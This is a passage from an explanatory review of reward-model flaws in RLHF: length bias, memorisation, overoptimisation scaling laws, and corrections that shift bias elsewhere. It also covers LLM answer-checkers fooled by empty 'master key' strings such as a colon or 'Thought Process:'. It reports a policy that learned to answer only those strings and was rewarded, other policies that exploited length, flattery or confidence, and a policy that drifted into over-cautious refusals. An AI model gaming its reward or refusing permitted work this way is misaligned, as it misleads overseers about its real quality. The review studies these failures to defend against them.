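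The correction reduced disagreement by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, so this training teaches a reward model to penalise it. That is a mistake when readers like the feature or the model already scores it low enough.

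### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its training data by memorising individual pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 versions of a small reward model on different parts of the same data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 versions and absent from that of the other five. They defined memorisation as

P(correct if the pair was in training) − P(correct if it was not).

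A pair's memorisation score would be 0.55 if the versions trained on it ranked it correctly 95 percent of the time and the others did so 40 percent of the time. The researchers calculated these scores for two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community, and looked for properties of the pairs that predicted the scores.

The researchers expected a good reward model to learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only subtle ones. Instead, their models improved most on pairs where people had a strong preference, which offer an easy way to reduce the training loss. The improvement did not carry over to similar pairs outside the training data.

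The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were built. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the strongest predictor in that dataset was which chatbot wrote each answer. The reward models learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots and had to memorise the cases where a less popular one won. In Community, they memorised the preferences of participants recruited in a second round, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less formal education. Neither pattern has much to do with what makes an answer good, so a policy could raise its reward by imitating a popular chatbot's style.

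The models relied on length more for new pairs than for pairs they had trained on, because they had memorised the training pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, including some where it was a single word. High accuracy on the training data can therefore hide a strong length bias. During RLHF, the policy's answers are all new to the reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that this allows reward hacking, but they did not train a policy to confirm it.

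The results show associations and don't prove what causes memorisation. Five versions per pair also give only a rough estimate of performance on unseen data. The main models had one billion parameters, but a smaller set of experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised against a flawed reward. Having people judge quality at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

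The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constant a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so they have different values in the two formulas.

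For best-of-n, the derivative a − 2b·d is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score reaches its maximum of a²/(4b). Take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, with a gold score of 1. The number of candidates follows from the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n:

| Candidates per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.75 |
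| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, even though the proxy scores the chosen answer much higher. For reinforcement learning, by the same calculation, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b for both methods, so quality held up longer under optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies started with higher gold scores and gained less from optimisation, and their quality peaked at almost the same divergence as that of smaller policies.

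"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it worked much like stopping the training early. The paper warns that this finding may depend on its training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does for a similar gain.

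Gao and colleagues use length to explain the eventual fall. If longer answers are always better within the range of lengths in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and optimisation then produces answers beyond that range, where the rule no longer holds. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Their curves measure the total damage, not how much of it came from length or any other feature.

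The gold model is itself a reward model, which limits what the experiment can detect. If it gives undeserved points for length, the proxies will learn to do the same, and the gold score will rise as the answers get longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The experiment therefore measures how well a proxy copies its labeller under optimization pressure and doesn't test whether the labeller's judgments are sound.

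Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design to find out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit gives up possible gains, while a higher one risks overoptimisation.

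Extra data gives diminishing returns because a logarithm grows slowly. If the formula's other constants stay the same, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. Extra comparisons also help only to the extent that the labels are right. If annotators favour lists too much, a reward model trained on more of their choices will learn that preference more precisely.

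Methods that train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

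## Attempts to remove length bias from reward models

Singhal and colleagues tried simple remedies for length bias, with mixed results. Researchers then concentrated on correcting the reward model itself. Their corrections weaken the link between length and reward, but some reward models now penalise long answers, and a correction can also push a policy towards a different surface feature.

### Fitting the effect of length

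The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per token from every reward, which assumes that each extra token inflates the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, checked this by training an ordinary reward model and then a much smaller model to predict its rewards from answer length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty large enough to correct the rewards of short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

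Zhao and colleagues could have subtracted the fitted curve from the reward. Instead they continued training the reward model with an extra term in its loss:

loss = preference loss + |correlation between the reward and the fitted curve|.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the extra term is zero when the curve no longer predicts the reward. Because the reward model's dependence on length changes as it trains, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The results for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B were:

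| | Uncorrected | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 80.7% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Length-controlled win rate, best of 8 answers | 68.3% | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Average length of the selected answer, in tokens | 148 | 144 | 125 |

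The correction also helped when Zhao and colleagues used the reward model to label pairs for DPO. With the correction, the trained policy's average answer shrank from 254 to 174 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate against the model's answers before any preference training rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

Accuracy fell on the pairs where the longer answer was preferred and rose on the others, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy had come from a shortcut, since ranking answers by length alone would score 100 percent on the pairs where it fell. But some of those longer answers were presumably preferred because they were more thorough. The researchers acknowledge that people often want detail, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. A training loss that pushes it to zero can also remove reward for useful detail.

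### Pairs that separate length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) changed the training data instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting information.

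Changing an answer's length while keeping its meaning can show whether a reward model relied on length. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If it then scores B above a version of A cut to B's length, the original preference probably depended on length. Kim and colleagues called a pair biased if more than half of these comparisons reversed the original preference, and found that 47 percent of pairs were biased. They then retrained the reward model on the reversed comparisons, with B as the winner, and on pairs in which an answer beats a worse version of the same length.

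A policy trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 19.0 percent for one trained with the original. The answers from the policy trained with the new reward model were little more than half as long as those from the other policy.

The gain is large, but the reward model that produced it is weak. It ranked 50.6 percent of pairs correctly on the first version of RewardBench, which is close to chance. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, it scored the shorter one higher 49.3 percent of the time, up from 24.9 percent before retraining. This shows that it stopped favouring length, but not that it learned to recognise better answers. The policy may have improved mainly because the original answers contained a lot of filler.

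The method also relies on a reward model to judge the shortened answer. If A loses something useful when GPT-4o-mini cuts it, the new training pair wrongly teaches that B was better than A even before the cut. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the wrong thing, but it discarded only about 1 percent of them.

Both studies also tested ODIN, an earlier reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. In Zhao and colleagues' best-of-8 test with Qwen, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 3 points. In Kim and colleagues' training runs, it scored almost 7 points below the uncorrected reward model. The studies differ in base model, data and training method, so success in one setting does not reliably predict success in another.

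### Averaging several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an answer exploiting a quirk of one model gains little. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final training on preferences. Even with separate pretraining, all members of an ensemble shared some errors.

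Averaging reward models does not remove a length bias they all share. Suppose each model's score is the answer's true quality, plus half a point for every extra 100 words, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.25, but the length bonus stays at half a point per 100 words. Using the lowest score instead would not remove the bonus either, because every model's score includes it.

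Reward models in an ensemble share a bonus for length because they learn from the same preference labels. Pretraining them separately makes them represent text differently, but it does not change those labels.

### Newer reward models that penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth was a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then had Llama expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words.

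A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. All five models failed this test. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but often chose it when it was long. The developers of several of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. These models had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long right one.

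A reader might reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a school mathematics problem, but not so far that a wrong answer wins. Overcorrecting for length also does harm where people want detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

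Fein and colleagues also tested how hedging affects reward models' scores by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version is more honest. A length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words.

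### Deleting a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected several of these biases without retraining anything. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and its last layer turns that list into a score. The researchers took the average activations for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

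new h = h − (p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far the activations point along p. If the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations, with weights v, the deletion subtracts (v·p)(p·h) from the score. Suppose v·p is 0.5, and p·h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer then has an undeserved lead of 1.5 points, which the deletion removes. If v·p is negative, the reward model penalises verbosity, and the same step removes the penalty. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the shape or sign of the length effect.

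For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In newer models the deletion reduced the penalty on long correct answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slipped from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method was less successful against other biases:

| Bias | Size before deletion | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for hedging | Accuracy down 22.6% when the right answer is hedged | Smaller in all five models |
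| Position of the right answer among the options | Deviations of 2 to 28% | Significantly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 24 to 63% of cases | No reduction without other losses |
| Preference for certain models' writing style | Average correlation about 0.1, up to 0.4 for some models | Too entangled with content for a simple deletion, in the researchers' view |

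Agreement with the user is hard to remove because it is often correct. The researchers used only questions that the reward model could answer unaided, so agreeing with a user's wrong answer was a clear error. But removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Even when deletion reduces a bias, it may also remove useful information. When Fein and colleagues deleted directions for stated confidence, one reward model became better at preferring high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for wrong ones, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.39. For another model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength deletion left it about the same. Engineers therefore have to test different deletion strengths on each reward model. Most of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, and none trained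 a policy on the corrected rewards.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues, whose first two authors also led the deletion study, did train policies. They call the failure they were looking for reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction for one bias leads the policy to exploit another feature. Their policy was Llama 3.2 3B, and the reward came from one of the 8-billion-parameter models in Fein and colleagues' tests. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times:

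| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

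The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, with no harm detected on the multiple-choice test. On open questions, however, the model was right much less often and stated slightly more confidence. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused both.

The size of the harm is uncertain. With four runs per setting, the 95 percent interval for the 41 percent figure is 29 to 52 percent. The changes under the weaker penalty were too small to distinguish from chance.

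The table also supports a more modest interpretation than substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from falling accuracy. The policy became overconfident mainly because it knew or recalled less, and the 4-point rise in stated confidence is weak evidence that it had started to exploit confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward now depended more on stated confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions.

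There was also little excess length to remove. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. The weaker penalty brought the average length back to roughly its starting point without a significant loss of accuracy, while the stronger one pushed it 22 tokens below that. The experiment is good evidence that an excessive length penalty can do damage that a standard test misses, but poor evidence about a penalty that only offsets the added length.

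Other research makes it plausible that a policy that can no longer gain from length could exploit other features instead. Wang and colleagues audited the same reward model and found ten features that it rewarded but a strong LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. When another group tested a similar length penalty, in work that Lamparth and colleagues also cite, the policy drifted into over-cautious refusals.

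### How removing one bias can strengthen another

An example with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose the length and confidence of the starting model's answers, in suitable units, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.6 points per unit of confidence, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1.

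The optimal policy again multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β). With a single feature x and a reward weight w, this turns the bell curve e^(−x²/2) into e^(−x²/2 + wx), which is the same curve centred on w. Training therefore shifts the average by w. When two features are correlated, rewarding one also moves the other:

shift in length = length weight − 0.5 × confidence weight

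shift in confidence = confidence weight − 0.5 × length weight.

With the original weights, length shifts by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and confidence by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The table shows what happens when an engineer changes only the weight on length:

| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.3 | +0.6 |
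| −0.5 (penalty) | −0.8 | +0.85 |

The weight on confidence is 0.6 in every row. Before the correction, the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, which cancelled most of the reward for confidence. With the length weight removed, confidence rises six times as much as before. Answers also become shorter than they were at the start, because confident answers tend to be short. Keeping a length weight of 0.3 would leave answer length unchanged.

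An engineer who inspected the corrected reward model would find no weight on length and the same weight on confidence as before. The problem comes from the correlation in the starting model's answers, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal it.

Shorter answers can also be more flattering, so a length penalty could favour flattery too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the policy did not become significantly more willing to drop an answer when a user objected.

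### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the question

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always tell whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the test uses the true quality of every answer.

It adds a third feature, true quality, to an example like the one above. The learned reward is the sum of length, a second surface feature and quality, each with a weight of 1, and the correction removes length. In the fixed test set, the three features are uncorrelated. The proof then considers four starting models that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Removing a length weight of 1 changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length, if β is 1:

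| Correlation of length with the second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but the second feature moves |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any test on those answers gives the same result in every row. Yet quality rises in two rows and falls in the other two. Predicting which will happen also requires knowing how the features correlate in the answers of the model that will be trained.

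Relocation here means any change in the second feature, including a fall. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, that feature would rise, as confidence did in the earlier example.

The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not that it usually does. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying quality and found that accuracy on RewardBench correlated with success in best-of-n selection (0.75) and in reinforcement learning (0.61). The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, an engineer can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what training will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

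Tests that only check how answers rank also fail to detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the ranking and accuracy stay the same. But a policy trained on the halved rewards behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled, because training depends on the ratio of the reward r to the penalty coefficient β. Any change in quality could then come from the smaller rewards rather than from removing the bias.

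Huang and colleagues correct for length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracting it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues found that, across five reward models, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 over all answers to a set of general questions. Among answers to the same question, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The curve mixes length differences between questions, some of which call for longer answers, with length differences between answers to the same question. Only the second kind affects best-of-n selection, which compares answers to one question.

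When each reward model chose among 64 answers, Huang's correction lowered the length-controlled win rate for two models, raised it for two and left one about the same. For one model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. Deleting a direction improved the win rate for four of the five models but left the fifth with a lower win rate than Huang's correction did. Lamparth and Fein developed the deletion method, so a comparison by an independent group would carry more weight.

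### A survey of 30 corrections and a proposed test

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these only the new retests showed this. Twelve others report that the resulting answers improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on answer quality. None of the 30 provides enough evidence to show that a bias disappeared without moving elsewhere, and none measured the confidence of the policy's answers. This missing evidence does not prove that the corrections failed.

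Nearly all the detailed results come from small models. Kim and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues used 7 and 9 billion, and the largest reward models in the two Stanford studies have 8 billion. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation before quality falls, so they might also separate length from quality better. However, training a larger model on the same choices would still favour rewarding length, and a larger policy might find other weaknesses more easily. The published experiments do not settle this, though leading developers could test it on their own models.

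Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing the answers a policy gives with and without the correction. An engineer uses each version of the reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, starting from the same model. A judge that does not share the reward model's criteria then measures whether the answers improved. The engineer also measures features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy where these apply, and repeats the test with a starting model from a different family. Reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction shows whether their scale has changed.

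If quality falls, the engineer can apply a quarter, half or three quarters of the correction. An improvement at one of these strengths means the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the answers worse, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias.

This takes more work than scoring a fixed set of answers, and it needs a trustworthy judge, which is hard to find for open-ended questions. A policy that passed checks for length, confidence and sycophancy could also still have learned to exploit a feature nobody checked, such as putting three spaces between words.

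## Answer checkers that accept answers with no content

Reward models are hard to correct partly because open-ended questions have no agreed right answer. Mathematics questions and many science questions do have one, so developers can reward a policy only when its final answer matches it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a principal way to improve language models' reasoning.

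The simplest checker is a program that compares two answers by fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this kind and found that the answers they accepted were almost always right. But the programs rejected an average of 14 percent of right answers, such as an angle given as 45° when the reference gave π/4. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, which sees the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise.

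Checking an answer against a reference looks easier than grading an essay because the judge doesn't have to work out the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested judges with and without the reference answer on hard mathematics problems, using an agreement score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. But the answers were genuine attempts at the problems, not text written to fool the judge.

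### A training run that stopped answering questions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the weakness when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its entire answer was "Thought Process:" on 94 percent of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." on another 3 percent. The judge marked about 90 percent of the model's answers as correct.

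The researchers then tested ten such answers, which they call "master keys", on many judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that merely open a solution: the two above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five datasets, three of mathematics problems and two covering many subjects. None of the ten answers can be right, so the share that a judge accepts is its false positive rate:

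| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one key on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

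Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. The general-purpose models had clear instructions to say no if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Newer versions have since replaced all of the general-purpose models.

The second column matters more in training, because a policy can settle on whichever answer works best. General-Verifier has a low average because it almost never accepted "Solution", but on the hardest mathematics problems it accepted "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time. Banning a list of phrases would not help much, because similar ones can also work. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for similar sentences and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the school arithmetic problems.

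### Why a judge might accept an empty answer

Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were hardly better than chance. The acceptance rate for empty answers rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

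Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's answer. They had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally, and other models less often. If the judge's solution matches the reference, the judge accepts any answer from the policy.

To test this idea, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 88 percent to zero on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and from 54 percent to zero on AIME (olympiad-level problems). On NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions), it fell only from 62 to 50 percent, so something other than solving the question must explain the remaining errors.

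A second experiment offers better support for the explanation. The researchers asked four judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows the average false positive rate for an immediate verdict, followed by the rate with reasoning and voting:

| Judge | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (high-school competitions) | AIME (olympiad level) |
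|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 88% | 22% → 52% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% → 96% | 79% → 81% | 54% → 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% → 78% | 86% → 43% | 82% → 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% → 97% | 88% → 83% | 89% → 57% |

For every judge, the change is least favourable on the easiest problems and most favourable on the hardest. Judges that solve the problem themselves would produce this pattern. On easy problems, written reasoning would lead them to the right answer, which matches the reference, but on hard ones they would often reach a different answer and reject the response.

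The explanation fits immediate verdicts less well. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 91 percent of the AIME problems when it could reply only yes or no. It is unlikely to have solved that many olympiad-level problems without written working, unless it remembered the answers. Both Llama models also accepted slightly more empty answers on AIME than on school arithmetic when they answered immediately. Zhao and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the cause of these immediate errors is still unclear.

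### Training on truncated answers

To fix this, they trained a judge to recognize unfinished answers. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier research, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which typically describes what to find. They labelled all of these fragments as wrong and added them to the data. None of the fragments matched any of the ten test answers.

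They used the combined data to train two judges, called Master-RMs, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the ten empty answers, the smaller judge had an average false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a maximum of 2.9 percent. The larger judge averaged 0.8 percent, with a maximum of 5.4 percent.

Most of the improvement occurred without the truncated answers. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained only on the original 160,000 examples, had an error rate of 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, which differed between the trained judges and the untrained one. Adding the truncated answers to the training data removed most of the remaining errors.

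Adding so many wrong answers did not make the judge too strict. On 500 ordinary answers, the smaller Master-RM's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On 2,500 answers, both models' agreement with GPT-4o was 0.91. Llama 3 70B also agreed fairly well with people, at 0.81, even though it accepted four out of five empty answers.

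Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired judge. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested the smaller Master-RM on a much larger pool of short strings that had fooled other judges. On 2 to 10 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset, at least one string fooled it, compared with more than 90 percent for most of the ordinary judges tested. The repair therefore protects against many, but not all, phrases that the judge never saw in training.

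### Long, hedged and contradictory answers

*Gaming the Answer Matcher*, published in January 2026, reached a more reassuring conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered about 3,600 questions from two difficult tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, in four ways:

- a normal answer of three or four sentences
- a long answer of 10 to 15 sentences
- a vague answer that could offer several possibilities if the model was unsure
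- a contradictory answer that gave the right solution first and a wrong one later, as if both were valid

The judges GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B compared these with the reference answers. The three manipulations usually lowered the average score. The main exception was Gemma on GPQA Diamond, but it was already a poor judge and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. The published effect sizes also include a few small score increases from other judges.

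A yes-or-no judge was harder to fool than one that could give partial credit. On GPQA Diamond, vague answers changed the verdict from no to yes on at most 9 percent of questions. When the judge gave scores from 0 to 1, they raised the score on 13 to 49 percent. The second range exaggerates the danger because it counts rises as small as 0.1 and ignores questions on which the score fell. However, a policy could still learn from such small rises, whereas a yes-or-no judge gives no reward for a partial match.

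The lower scores don't prove that the judges resisted manipulation. The models wrote a new answer for each condition, and the instructions for vague answers said accuracy was unnecessary. Many of those answers were probably worse than the normal ones and deserved a lower score. The study also didn't isolate the effect of length, whereas Higgins and Heilman did by padding existing answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

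The most likely reason is that the second study never tested an empty answer. A long or vague answer still contains claims that a judge can compare with the reference, but a colon contains none. Li and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. When their strings were the whole answer, most general-purpose judges accepted at least one of them on nearly every question. When they added the strings to a wrong solution instead, the false positive rate was at most 23 percent for the Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5 percent for a small Llama model, and 58 percent for Omni-Judge.

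The results also depend on which judges were tested. Only Qwen2.5-7B was used in both studies, and it was among the more resistant general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' test. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* included neither the Llama models nor Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted most empty answers.

Its prompt may also have helped. The instructions were to be a "strict grader" and to consider only whether the response matched the reference, not whether it was correct, which could discourage a judge from solving the question. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that prompts matter. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4 percent of empty symbols, such as a lone bracket, in their tests, but it accepted a full stop about two thirds of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained judges leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsensical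 answers.

Yes-or-no scoring cannot explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues used it too. Testing the same judges on the ten empty answers under both prompts could separate the other causes.

### When a wrong verdict ruins training

A policy can learn well from a checker that makes many random mistakes. If the checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, right answers earn 1 − *a* − *b* more reward on average. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, so right answers earned only 0.2 more on average. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct.

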